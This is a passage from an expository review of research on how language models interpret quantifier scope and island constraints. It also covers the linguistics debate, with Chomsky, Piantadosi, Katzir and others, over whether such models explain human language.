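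The unambiguous sentences provide a scale for these advantages. "A different student read each book" allows only the inverse reading, yet the singular still has a 2-bit advantage, which therefore cannot come from scope. The advantage is 3 bits larger for the ambiguous sentence and 1 bit larger again for the sentence with "the same student", which suggests that the model's predictions mostly follow surface scope. If scope had no effect on them, the advantage would be about the same in all three rows. The controls are imperfect, since "different" may make a plural noun more likely just because the two often occur together.

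### Choosing the likelier reading

In *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, Saba (2023) claimed that language models of any size would always get certain problems wrong, including quantifier scope. When Saba asked a chatbot how many states "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment" refers to, it answered "one". It also answered that "A journalist from the BBC is always present in every civil war" refers to a single journalist.

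A larger test soon contradicted the general claim. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) started with sentences from the logic puzzles of the American law school admission test. They kept 153 for which at least 75% of people chose the same reading, which was surface scope in 112 and inverse scope in 41. They gave the model each sentence with two statements, one for each reading, and it had to choose the more likely one. Each item appeared twice, with the statements in opposite orders, so a model that always chose the first would score 50%. As a control, they also presented the two statements without the ambiguous sentence.

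| | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| people | 90% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 91% | 75% |
| Llama 2 70B | 88% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 58% | 58% |

GPT-4 could often guess the answer because one statement was more plausible by itself, but seeing the sentence raised its accuracy by another 23 points. The two weakest models in the table gained nothing from it. On a larger set of 837 sentences, most written by GPT-4 and checked by people, GPT-4 scored 96% with the sentence and 72% without it. Several model generations ago, then, size and training had already overcome the failure that Saba considered permanent.

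However, a model can score well without using inverse scope. Kamath and colleagues give the example "Every conference attendee attended a networking event", which people take to mean that everyone went to the same event. The surface reading, that each person attended some event, is also true in that situation. A model could therefore choose the right statement from its knowledge of conferences, without giving "a networking event" wide scope. The test is stronger for sentences with "a" before "every", because some situations fit only their inverse reading.

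### Detecting that a sentence has two readings

In a second experiment, Kamath and colleagues used sentences without a strongly preferred reading, and compared continuations. "Bachi usually meets two professors" can describe a different pair on each occasion (surface scope) or the same pair every time (inverse scope). "It's a different pair each time" fits the first reading, and "He likes those two professors" fits the second. Each ambiguous sentence had a control that allowed only the inverse continuation, as "Bachi usually meets the same two professors" would. The score is

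α = log [P(surface continuation | ambiguous) / P(inverse continuation | ambiguous)] − log [P(surface continuation | control) / P(inverse continuation | control)]

The score should be positive, because the surface continuation makes sense after the ambiguous sentence but not after the control. Text-davinci-003 had a positive score on all 29 original items and on 90% of a larger set of 110. For the smallest GPT-2, the figures were 52% and 80%. Kamath and colleagues also calculated a similar score from people's ratings of how natural each continuation sounded. Its correlation with text-davinci-003's scores was 0.62 on the small set and 0.48 on the large one.

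They concluded that the models are sensitive to the presence of two readings. The score can't establish this, because a model that had only the surface reading would get an even higher α. It would assign a high probability to "a different pair" after the ambiguous sentence but not after the control. To show that both readings are available, the test would also need a control limited to surface scope, such as "Bachi meets a new pair of professors every time". The probability of "a different pair" after the ambiguous sentence should then fall between its probabilities after the two controls.

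### Paraphrases and internal activity

In *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs*, Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme (2023) asked models to translate ambiguous sentences into logical formulas, which state the scope explicitly. The models' scope preferences matched people's, but a model that produced one reading usually never produced the other. People varied more. Three annotators judged 80 examples of several kinds of ambiguity and all agreed on only 42. By contrast, Codegen-16B, a model trained largely on code, gave the same extreme probability to most of the scope examples.

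A model's translation therefore shows its default reading, not every reading it could use. Kamath and colleagues report that models produced both formulas more accurately when the prompt included worked examples, so some failures may have come from the unfamiliar task. An English paraphrase avoids the logical notation but can keep the ambiguity. For example, "Every book was read by a student" is no clearer than the original.

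Researchers could also train a probe to identify the reading from a model's internal activity, but *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out that the model may not use the information a probe finds. Scope adds another problem because the probe needs training examples labelled with the right reading. The probe may simply detect the story if the labels come from a story before the sentence, or plausibility if they come from human preferences.

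Changing a model's internal activity provides better evidence. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports such an experiment on sentences that initially mislead readers, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Readers tend to take "the deer" as the object of "hunted" rather than the subject of a new clause. The researchers found internal features that respond to subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. Strengthening the subject features, switching off the object features and adjusting the clause-ending features reversed the model's preference, while switching off the same number of random features had no effect. A similar experiment on scope would still need a follow-up sentence that indicates the reading, such as "The students were tired", and the same unambiguous controls.

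### English and Chinese

Some Mandarin speakers may accept inverse scope, contrary to the standard descriptions, but less readily than English speakers do. A model that has learned this difference should assign inverse scope a lower probability in Mandarin than in English. *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2025) tested this with 60 sentences in each language. Half had the order "Every child climbed a tree" and half "A child climbed every tree". Each sentence followed a story that supported either surface or inverse scope, and the study measured how improbable the sentence was under the models after each story.

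They tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Two were versions of BERT, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. The table shows how much more surprising the sentence was after the inverse story than after the surface story for four of the next-token models. A positive number means a preference for surface scope.

| Model and main training language | English, every … a | Chinese, every … a | English, a … every | Chinese, a … every |
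|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, English | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| GPT-2, Chinese | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama 7B, English | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Llama 7B, Chinese | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

People preferred surface scope in both orders. The models mostly did too for "every … a", but they tended toward inverse scope for "a … every". The "a … every" result matters because, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, "every … a" is a poor test of inverse scope.

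The wording of the stories may explain part of the reversal. In the example that Fang and colleagues give for "A child climbed every tree", the surface story is about "a boy" and never uses "child". The inverse story is about "three children" and includes "each child climbed to the top of the tree". A model could assign the target sentence a higher probability after the inverse story simply because "child climbed" had just appeared. In the Chinese example for "every … a", only the surface story contains the whole target sentence, which favours surface scope. If other items have the same imbalance, the scores partly measure repetition.

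The comparison between languages is also less favourable to the models than the researchers suggest. They found that the two BERT models gave inverse scope a lower surprisal in English than in Chinese, which matches people's judgments. But raw surprisal also depends on how well a model has learned each language and how it divides the text into tokens. Subtracting the surprisal after the surface story reduces the effect of these differences. For "every … a", the extra surprisal of inverse scope was then smaller in Chinese than in English in all seven models, the opposite of the human pattern.

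To measure similarity to people, Fang and colleagues compared the distribution of each model's responses, P, with the distribution of human ratings, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and a lower divergence gives a higher similarity score. The human ratings came from native speakers and learners of both languages, who had judged a smaller set of related items. Most groups had similarity scores above 0.7, and the GPT models scored highest. However, a model can score high even when its preference is the reverse of the human one. For "a … every", the models were most similar to native English speakers, although those speakers preferred surface scope and several models preferred inverse scope.

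The researchers also prompted DeepSeek-R1, a newer reasoning model, to estimate the probability of each sentence after its story. It favoured surface scope in 96.7% of the Chinese cases and just over 73% of the English ones, which is closer to the human pattern, but the probabilities it stated may not match those it assigns to the words. The published version, *Semantic Capacity in Language Learners and LLMs* (Fang, Li and Cong, 2026), also reports that prompting models to act as monolingual or bilingual speakers changed their behaviour.

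### Unlikely readings and impossible readings

A model that always favors surface scope will appear to have learned that "every play" cannot take scope outside its clause in "A reviewer thinks every play will fail". But it will also favor surface scope in "A reviewer attended every play", where speakers can get the inverse reading. Fang and colleagues make the same point about Chinese, noting that surprisal shows which reading is more likely but not whether the grammar permits the other one. They suggest asking models for ratings on a seven-point scale.

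Kamath and colleagues also tested models on which readings are possible, using a format from an earlier study by Alisa Liu and others. The models had to mark as true or false statements that an ambiguous sentence "may", "may not", "cannot" or "can only" have a given meaning. GPT-4 was right 64% of the time and the Llama 2 models between 44% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the models have learned more than their answers to such questions reflect. The models may also have learned which reading is likely without learning which readings are possible. All the sentences were ambiguous, so the test had no cases where a reading was unavailable.

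There seem to be no published tests of scope islands, frozen scope or Fox's economy condition in language models. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues does not cover quantifier scope.

The closest experiment concerns how far a quantifier's influence extends to the right. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, used sentences like these:

- Every farmer worked in the field before he dreamed of the harvest.
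- #Every farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest.

The symbol # marks an odd continuation. "He" can vary with "every farmer" in the same sentence but not in the next one. With "a farmer", "he" works in both places, so splitting the sentence in two should lower the probability of the continuation more with "every" than with "a". The Llama 3 models showed this pattern in about 75% of items, compared with nearly 100% for people and 50% for guessing.

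Other results suggest that the models partly relied on particular words. They correctly preferred "It was away on the meadow" after "The farmer owned a cow" rather than after "The farmer didn't own a cow". But when the researchers added "In fact" to the continuation, every model preferred it after the sentence with "didn't", while people's preferences stayed the same. Even a perfect score would leave scope islands untested, because this experiment does not measure whether "every" can take scope over a phrase that comes before it.

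### A 2×2 test of scope islands

*Linguistic explanation and domain specialization* contrasts "An author read every book" with "An author thought every book was good". The pair illustrates the island well, but the two sentences describe different situations. A better test would compare "made sure", which lets "every" take scope outside its clause, with "thought", which does not. Both verbs can take the same clause and be tested with the same two stories.

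In the first story, one student books taxis for all three speakers at a conference. In the second, three students each book a taxi for a different speaker. After each story, the model judges whether one of the sentences in the table is true. Each score is log₂ [P("true") / P("false")], and the values are invented.

| Sentence | One student | Three students | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student made sure that every speaker had a ride. | 6 | 3 | 3 |
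| A student thought that every speaker had a ride. | 5 | −4 | 9 |

In the second story, no student made sure that all three speakers had a ride, or thought that they did. Both sentences are therefore false on the surface reading and true only if "every speaker" takes scope over "a student". The drop of 3 bits for "made sure" measures the ordinary cost of inverse scope. The scope-island effect is the additional drop for "thought":

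9 − 3 = 6 bits

A model that was merely biased against inverse scope would have two equal drops. The score of −4 means that the model gives "false" 16 times the probability of "true", which cannot be read from the difference.

One serious alternative explanation is that a model might accept "made sure" only because every speaker gets a ride in both stories. Replacing "every speaker" with "the speakers" would test this, because "A student made sure that the speakers had a ride" suggests that one student took care of them all. If the model accepts this sentence just as readily in the second story, its success with "every" is weak evidence that it handles scope correctly.

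The same method would work for frozen scope. Suppose Amy sends three articles to three reviewers, one each. "Amy sent an article to every reviewer" is true on its inverse reading, while "Amy sent a reviewer every article" should be false. In the comparison story, one reviewer gets all three articles and the other two both get the same one of the three, which makes both sentences true on their surface readings.

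To test scope economy, the story could have three women who each watch a different movie and a man, John, who watches all three. "A woman watched every movie, and a man did too" can then be true, but "A woman watched every movie, and John did too" should be false.

People would have to judge the same items, because the human contrast is unlikely to be absolute. Some adults in Syrett and Lidz's experiment accepted the wider reading of a finite clause, so a model that never accepted it would be stricter than those adults.

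## Whether passing the tests explains human language

Even if a language model matched people on every island and scope test, researchers would disagree about what the match showed. Some would conclude only that the model predicts people's judgments well. Others would conclude that children need no innate knowledge of islands, or that linguists should replace their theories with models. These conclusions require different evidence, and much of the debate since 2023 comes from researchers treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

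### Four claims

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The model's scores match people's judgments. | human ratings of the same sentences, with controls for word frequency and complexity |
| Learnability | A learner with no built-in island constraint can acquire the pattern from text. | a general-purpose model, a known training text and a test that only the real constraint can pass; for claims about children, no more text than a child hears |
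| Representation | The model stores and uses the pattern as people do. | experiments on the model's internal activity, and evidence about the same steps in people, such as reading times |
| Explanation | The model reveals why people have the constraint. | a principle from which the constraint follows, and which also predicts what would happen with other input or in other languages |

Two models could predict the same sentence ratings by different mechanisms, so accurate predictions don't show that a model explains human language. A linguist could also have the right explanation and still predict ratings badly, because ratings depend on memory, plausibility and word choice as well as on grammar.

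### What Chomsky asks of a theory

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use that knowledge when tired, distracted or short of memory. The usual illustration is a sentence like "The dog the rat the cat ate scared ran", which is grammatical but overloads memory. A theory of competence therefore doesn't have to predict every low acceptability rating, as long as something else explains the others.

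The same book sets two standards. A grammar of English is descriptively adequate if it correctly describes what speakers know. A general theory of language is explanatorily adequate if it also explains how a child could arrive at that grammar rather than another that fits the same input. The rule that an embedded question can't contain a gap whose filler is outside it is a description. Subjacency was Chomsky's attempt at an explanation, since a child born with it would not have to infer the ban from the absence of such questions. The theory also has to allow for Norwegian children, who learn that some of these gaps are acceptable.

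A language model's place in this scheme is unclear because its training text is a product of performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* distinguishes models of performance, competence and acquisition, and suggests that language models trained under plausible conditions could help test hypotheses about more than usage. *Modelling Language* (2024) defends another interpretation, that the model describes a public language, the set of conventions a community shares. Veres had objected in 2022 that a model describes only its training text. The reply is that a compressed image file reproduces one picture as closely as possible, whereas training a language model favours patterns that carry over to new text. Success on newly written test sentences supports this reply. But a model of a public language would support only the prediction claim, because shared conventions don't show how any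 one speaker's mind represents them.

### Chomsky's case against language models

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) base their criticism on the difference between prediction and explanation. Someone who lets go of an apple can describe what happens ("The apple falls") or predict it beforehand. An explanation adds that gravity caused the fall and that the apple would not have fallen without it. They argue that machine learning only describes and predicts, whereas a child builds a grammar from very little data with the help of an innate system that limits which languages people can learn. They also claim that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly impossible languages just as easily as human ones, but experiments have given mixed results.

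Their linguistic example is "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They thought a program might well take it to mean that John won't talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, points out that models available at the time already interpreted the sentence correctly. This undermines the example but not the essay's main argument, which is that even correct predictions would explain nothing.

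That argument confuses whether a program can give explanations with whether scientists can use the program to explain something. Chomsky and colleagues complain that such programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax, but most English speakers can't either, and the essay itself describes the child as building a grammar unconsciously. A program therefore doesn't have to be able to explain the rules to be a good model of a speaker.

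Scientists can use models to answer some counterfactual questions. They can train the same network design on Norwegian instead of English and find that the filler's effect inside "whether" clauses changes. This shows that the training language causes the difference in the network, but experiments on the network can't show whether the same cause operates in children.

### Piantadosi's case for models as theories

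Piantadosi (2024) argues in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that language models are themselves theories of language, and better ones than generative linguistics has produced. In the chapter's 2023 preprint, Piantadosi said that the models undermine "virtually every strong claim" for innateness, but the published abstract says only that they undermine strong claims.

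The argument that models are theories starts from an example in physics. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance r or with distance squared. One equation can cover both possibilities:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

If α = 1, only the first term remains, and if α = 0, only the second. Fitting α to the measurements is therefore a way of choosing between two theories. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers in place of α, so on this view training searches an enormous space of theories of English for one that predicts text well.

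Piantadosi concedes that the winning theory may be hard to read, and illustrates this by rewriting the equation:

F(r, α) = [α(r − 1) + 1] / log((eʳ)ʳ)

The denominator equals r², so this is the same function, but few people could tell at a glance which value of α gives which law. The numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret in the same way, and there are vastly more of them.

Piantadosi argues against Chomsky that engineers built language models without island constraints, movement or any of the other principles that generative linguists considered necessary, yet the models produce long, grammatical and novel text. A version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90% on SyntaxGym, a public collection of grammar tests. Piantadosi complains that generative linguists have not tried out their own theories on these tests. The models' success counts against the claim that nobody could learn such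 patterns without those principles, but it doesn't show that children lack the principles, because a child might learn from far less text by other means.

Piantadosi answers the objection that a model cannot explain why languages are as they are by pointing out that Newton's laws don't explain why those laws hold and not others. It is also fair to object that Chomsky's explanations stop somewhere too, often at an innate operation whose simplicity he asserts without comparing it with alternatives. But Piantadosi suggests that languages get their form from communication, memory, culture and weak biases that grow over generations. These explanations come from other research, and a language model adds little to them. Piantadosi's claim that factors such as memory and discourse seem to explain islands very well is too strong, because Cartner and colleagues found subject-island effects of nearly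 the same size in three constructions with different discourse roles.

### Katzir's reply

Katzir (2023), in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*, requires at minimum that a model draw the same distinctions as a person after the same amount of linguistic input. To illustrate, Katzir showed GPT-4 a pair of sentences that differed in across-the-board movement, and GPT-4 preferred the ungrammatical one. One exchange with a chatbot is weak evidence, and Llama 3.2 3B later succeeded on the pattern. But Katzir had already argued that success with even more text would not change the conclusion, because children don't need that much.

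Katzir's second argument concerns patterns across languages. In English, "with a hammer" is not a possible answer to "How did you know the man who broke the window?", because "how" can't refer to the breaking. Linguists have found no language in which the equivalent question allows that answer. Quantifiers show a similar pattern. Suppose "Gleeb boys smoke" meant that there are more boys than smokers. The verb "outnumber" easily expresses this idea, but no known language has a quantifier like "gleeb". Checking whether every boy smokes requires looking only at the boys, but checking whether gleeb boys smoke would also require counting smokers who are not boys.

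Katzir argues that a theory of the human mind has to explain such gaps, and that nothing in a language model's design does. Piantadosi answers that more general principles can explain the quantifier pattern and that experiments with children have given mixed results. Training models on text with an added word like "gleeb" would at least test Katzir's assumption that the models have no bias against such a word.

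Katzir also disputes Piantadosi's comparison of language models to automated scientists. GPT-4 received a list of strings with as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's, such as "aabccd". When asked for more, it produced strings that included e's and did not keep the counts matched. In earlier work, Katzir and colleagues had trained networks to minimise the combined length of the descriptions of the network and the data, a standard way of rewarding simple theories. Those networks found perfect solutions to patterns that conventionally trained networks missed.

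This result supports Katzir's view that standard training produces models that are poor scientists. But a preference for short descriptions is not specific to language, so the result also shows how a general-purpose learner can succeed where current language models fail. Their failure is therefore weaker evidence that children need a specifically linguistic bias.

### Same behaviour, different mechanism

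Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, argue that two systems can look the same from outside but work differently. They give the example of two identical-looking clocks, one digital and one analogue. Knowing how one works doesn't reveal how the other does.

Piantadosi accepts that matching behaviour doesn't prove a matching mechanism, but replies that science rarely offers proof. Successful predictions make a theory more probable. Bayes' rule, which Piantadosi recommends for such cases, shows by how much. If "same" means that the model works as people do and "pass" means that it passes a test, then

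P(same | pass) / P(different | pass) = [P(pass | same) / P(pass | different)] × [P(same) / P(different)]

Suppose a model with the human mechanism would certainly pass. How much a pass raises the odds that a model has that mechanism then depends on how often models with other mechanisms pass. If they pass 80% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.25, but if they pass 5% of the time, it multiplies them by 20. On the wh-island pairs that differ only in "that" and "whether", a 5-gram model that cannot connect "what" to its gap scored 100%, so a good score on those pairs hardly changes the odds.

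Kodner and colleagues add that good predictions don't guarantee a good theory. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy at first predicted the positions of the planets better than Copernicus's did. They also object to the example of gravity, because the two candidate laws came from physics and fitting α only selected between them. Researchers now use neural networks to predict how three bodies move under one another's gravity, a problem with no general formula, but nobody proposes replacing the theory of gravity with the network.

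This is the most effective reply to Piantadosi. Linguistics supplied the candidate rules for islands too, and without Ross's thesis researchers would hardly have known which sentences to give the models. The reply is weaker support for the claim that generative linguistics already has the right explanation. Subjacency needed extra conditions to derive the wh-island, and it doesn't predict that the effect shrinks by half when "which car" replaces "what".

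### Does opacity disqualify a theory?

Kodner and colleagues argue that nobody understands how large models produce their output, so the models can't explain anything. Piantadosi answers that some true theories may be beyond human intuition, as quantum mechanics seems to be. The comparison doesn't help much, because physicists can write the equations of quantum mechanics in a few lines and use them to predict the results of new experiments, even though they find the theory strange. The numbers inside a trained English model are also explicit, but they can't be used to predict anything about Norwegian.

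The learner, which consists of the network design, the training procedure and the training text, is a better candidate for a theory than the trained network. Researchers can describe the learner briefly and obtain predictions for any language by training a new model. A trained network, like a human brain, is something for a theory to explain. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues make a similar distinction in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, where they write that a network is no more a theory of language than a human brain is.

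Opacity therefore does not weaken the prediction claim, and it only slightly weakens the learnability claim, which depends on a model's training data and output. It is a serious obstacle to the representation claim, although experiments that swap filler information between sentences have begun to reduce it. Kodner and colleagues also object that companies keep the details of their models secret. That secrecy is a good reason to avoid commercial models in research, and most surprisal studies of islands have avoided them.

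### Does excess training data?

Kodner and colleagues estimate that children hear at most about ten million words a year. Piantadosi accepts that large models get thousands of times more words than a child but suspects that most of that data teaches them word meanings and facts about the world. In support, he cites research in which models learned most features of grammar from 10 to 100 million words.

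Kodner and colleagues distrust the tests behind such findings. They examined the subject-verb agreement sentences in BLiMP, which are supposed to test whether a model can match a verb with a distant subject. In two-thirds of them, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between the two, but the subject is always the first noun. A model could therefore get every item right by matching the verb to the first noun, with no knowledge of sentence structure.

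Kodner and colleagues also appeal to mathematical results on learning. No procedure can learn every computable language from every kind of data in a realistic amount of time, so a learner that succeeds with little data must favour some languages over others. They argue that if small models ever succeed, it will be because of such biases, and they ask what these would be if not a form of universal grammar, the innate knowledge that generative linguists propose. Piantadosi replies that a bias need not be specific to language.

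Piantadosi's argument is stronger on this point. A preference for nearby words would help with many kinds of sequence, while the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is meant to show that learners need biases specific to language. But Kodner and colleagues are right that a network is not a blank slate. Even with identical data, the choice of training task can change what a network learns. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald describe recurrent networks that learned to turn statements into questions by a rule based on word order. Language models trained on the same data with a more realistic task learned the rule based on sentence structure.

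Piantadosi also argues that a learner may not need much data to choose among even a huge range of possible grammars, because each bit of information can halve the number of candidates. Twenty bits could pick out one grammar from 2²⁰, or about a million, but only if the input contains the right twenty bits. For wh-islands, much of the evidence is that people don't ask certain questions, and a learner can use that evidence only if it is built to treat the absence of those questions as informative.

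A model trained on more words than a child hears can show that text contains the pattern, but not that a child could find it there. Training models on less text could overcome this practical limitation, but for wh-islands the evidence from child-sized training text is still weak.

### Does mixing up probability and grammaticality?

People can recognise an unlikely sentence as correct and a likely one as wrong. Ziv and colleagues give the example "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". Speakers are prone to this error because "cabinet" is singular and close to the verb, but they can recognise the mistake. Katzir argues that a language model does not distinguish between likelihood and correctness. Asked to continue a sentence, ChatGPT chose the common but ungrammatical "are" over the correct but less expected "destroys".

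A theory can use probabilities without equating grammatical with probable, which would be a mistake. To predict ratings, a generative grammar needs an added account of memory and plausibility, just as a language model needs a rule for turning probabilities into judgments, such as comparing matched sentences. Wang and colleagues found information about grammaticality in models' internal activity that was partly separate from probability, which casts doubt on Katzir's claim that the distinction between grammatical and probable is "entirely foreign" to the models.

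Katzir also argues that language models have no gap between competence and performance. People who misread a sentence with several embedded clauses often get it right with more time, whereas more time would not have helped GPT-3.5. This argument is weaker for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and can correct mistakes that way. However, island tests use word probabilities produced without such steps, and nobody has shown that a model's corrections resemble a speaker's rereading. Researchers who want to treat a model as a theory of competence still have to say which of its outputs reflect that competence.

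None of this affects the use of a model as a counterexample, which doesn't need a separate notion of grammaticality.

### Proxies and counterexamples

Ziv and colleagues reject the idea that current language models are good theories of human language, but they consider a more modest use for them. A different theory might hold that children have few biases specific to language but, unlike language models, have limited working memory and distinguish grammatical sentences from likely ones. Researchers may not be able to run a learner like this on realistic input, but a language model could stand in for it. If the model learned island constraints without having them built in, the hypothetical learner might learn them too.

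Their main complaint is that nobody has specified how the imagined learner works. They are right, but the problem affects their own experiments too. They take the failure of smaller models on parasitic gaps as a sign that a neutral learner would also fail. Without knowing that learner's design, we can't tell whether it shares the weakness that caused the failure. Whether such models succeed or fail, the results are weak evidence about a theory that doesn't specify its learner.

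Ziv and colleagues also note that even if a neutral learner succeeded, a theory that posits strong linguistic biases could still be better, because it might explain why the same patterns recur across languages. They distinguish the claim about learnability from the claim about explanation more clearly than most participants in the debate do.

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues take the less demanding counterexample position. They hold that a general-purpose network counts against innateness if it learns the correct generalisation from text reasonably close to what a child hears, even if it does not resemble a person in any other way.

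GPT-2 did well on most of the paper's grammar tests, but not all. The filler "who" had no effect on its predictions in sentences such as "I know who the nurse admitted _ after she inspected _ yesterday". In sentences like "The author with the senators hurt herself", it preferred the correct "herself" to "themselves" only 21% of the time. GPT-2 had also read far more than a child hears, as the paper acknowledges.

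Their account of what a success means is also useful for islands. A model might have seen many sentences with the same structure as the test sentence and learned to put new words into that structure. Or it might have seen the parts of the structure only separately and combined them. Both are forms of generalisation, but combining parts is closer to what the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what was in the training text. The Norwegian study is valuable partly because the researchers searched the models' training text for the relevant gaps.

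Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues contrast using a network as a counterexample with the much stronger use of treating it as a hypothesis about how people represent and process syntax. Only the stronger use commits its supporters to a claim about how people represent syntax.

### Models as sources of hypotheses

In a 2025 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald argued that language models should change how linguists work but not replace their theories. They compared language models to the model organisms that biologists study. A network is one example of how a system can learn and represent linguistic structure, and linguists can ask whether people do it the same way. For example, Boguraev and Mahowald formed their hypothesis about two kinds of "and" by examining GPT-2.

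Two of the published responses, one by Philip Resnik and the other by Nair and Phillips, question whether such hypotheses are likely to be right. Both draw on David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. They object that two systems that solve the same problem don't necessarily use the same procedure. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to write English by reading everything ever published, and sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours.

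Futrell and Mahowald reply that linguists would still be foolish not to study the aliens. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by echoes, yet a dolphin scientist could learn a lot from a shark, including which assumptions about hunting were wrong. The reply justifies using models as a source of ideas, because an idea can be useful wherever it came from. But it gives no reason to believe a particular idea before someone has tested it in people, and most of that testing has not yet been done for islands.

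They also think that models change the question about innateness. The biases of large networks seem to be soft preferences from several sources, some useful for tasks other than language, rather than a short list of forbidden grammars. They accept that children may have innate biases, even ones specific to language, but they reject the assumption that learning can succeed only if biases are narrowly linguistic and absolute.

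### The debate in 2026

The responses to Futrell and Mahowald's article, and their reply of April 2026, show that the sides still disagree sharply. The article centers on a conversation between Norm, a formal linguist, and Claudette, a computational scientist. Rawski and Heinz called its moderation an illusion in which "Norm is on the menu". Bolhuis and colleagues described language models as "useless for linguistics" because they are probabilistic systems that learn from strings of words. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system can learn from strings without being limited to patterns in strings, just as children learn from sound without representing only sound. They are clearly right about this, and swaps that carry filler information from one construction to another are direct evidence for it.

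A newer disagreement is over which linguistic tradition the models' success supports. In *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), McCoy argues that language models and generative theories are more compatible than they appear, since a network could work by implementing the structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and say it would be a "striking victory" for generative linguistics if a learner with few biases arrived at those structures by itself. But they think the models' success so far favours the rival tradition, which holds that people learn language from patterns of use. Engineers did build the models on that tradition's ideas, but this history doesn't show what structures the trained models contain.

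Generative linguists also disagree among themselves. Chesi (2025), in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?*, accepts part of Piantadosi's criticism, including the evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. According to a reply by Ramchand (2025), Chesi proposes that generative linguists state their theories precisely enough to compare them with language models on a standard set of data. This would answer Piantadosi's complaint that they avoid such comparisons. A shared set of judgments could measure descriptive success but not explanatory adequacy, which concerns how a child arrives at the grammar.

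In January 2026, Ziv and colleagues concluded that the models and patterns they had examined gave no reason to change linguistic theory. Their conclusion is narrow because they tested only two patterns with double gaps, one restriction on subjects and a few altered word orders. They did not test ordinary wh-islands.

### A model that passes every wh-island test

Suppose a model passed all the tests that the evidence so far suggests. "Whether" would weaken the filler's effect much more than "that" does, in questions, relative clauses and clefts. The island effect would shrink by about half when "which car" replaced "what". The preference for "her" over "his" would persist inside the clause, and the filler would regain its effect once the clause ended. No published model seems to have passed all of these tests. If one did, what the result showed about human language would depend on how much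 text the model had learned from.

| Claim | After a child's amount of language | After trillions of words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | met | met |
| Learnability | met, for children's input too | met only for very large amounts of text |
| Representation | not settled | not settled |
| Explanation | partly met | not met |

A model that passed the tests would predict English speakers' average judgments of these sentences, but it might not predict judgments of other islands or the judgments of individual speakers who disagree with the average.

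If a model trained on 30 million words of mostly conversational text passed the wh-island tests, that would also refute the claim that no general-purpose learner could acquire wh-islands from what a child hears. A nativist could still reply that children use an innate constraint, and that might be true, but the difficulty of learning wh-islands would no longer be a reason to believe it. If the model had been trained on trillions of words, passing would show only that the pattern is present in a very large body of text, which few nativists have denied.

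The tests would leave the representation claim open, because they measure only outputs. Researchers would first have to find out whether the model's filler information is missing inside the "whether" clause or is present but unused. They would then need evidence that distinguishes the same two possibilities in people. Phillips's reading experiment on parasitic gaps suggests that they could get such evidence.

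The claim that passing the tests explains human language has two parts. The first is why an English-speaking child ends up with the constraint. The model trained on as much language as a child hears would provide a possible answer, and researchers could test it by removing particular kinds of sentence from the training text until the model no longer showed the constraint. If English-learning children who rarely heard those sentences also acquired the constraint late, the answer would be much more convincing.

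Explaining human language also means explaining why languages have wh-islands at all. Even a perfect score in English helps little with this, because networks of the same design learn the opposite pattern from Norwegian. It would be more informative to compare how easily models learn the English rule and its reverse, and to simulate how any preference builds up over generations.
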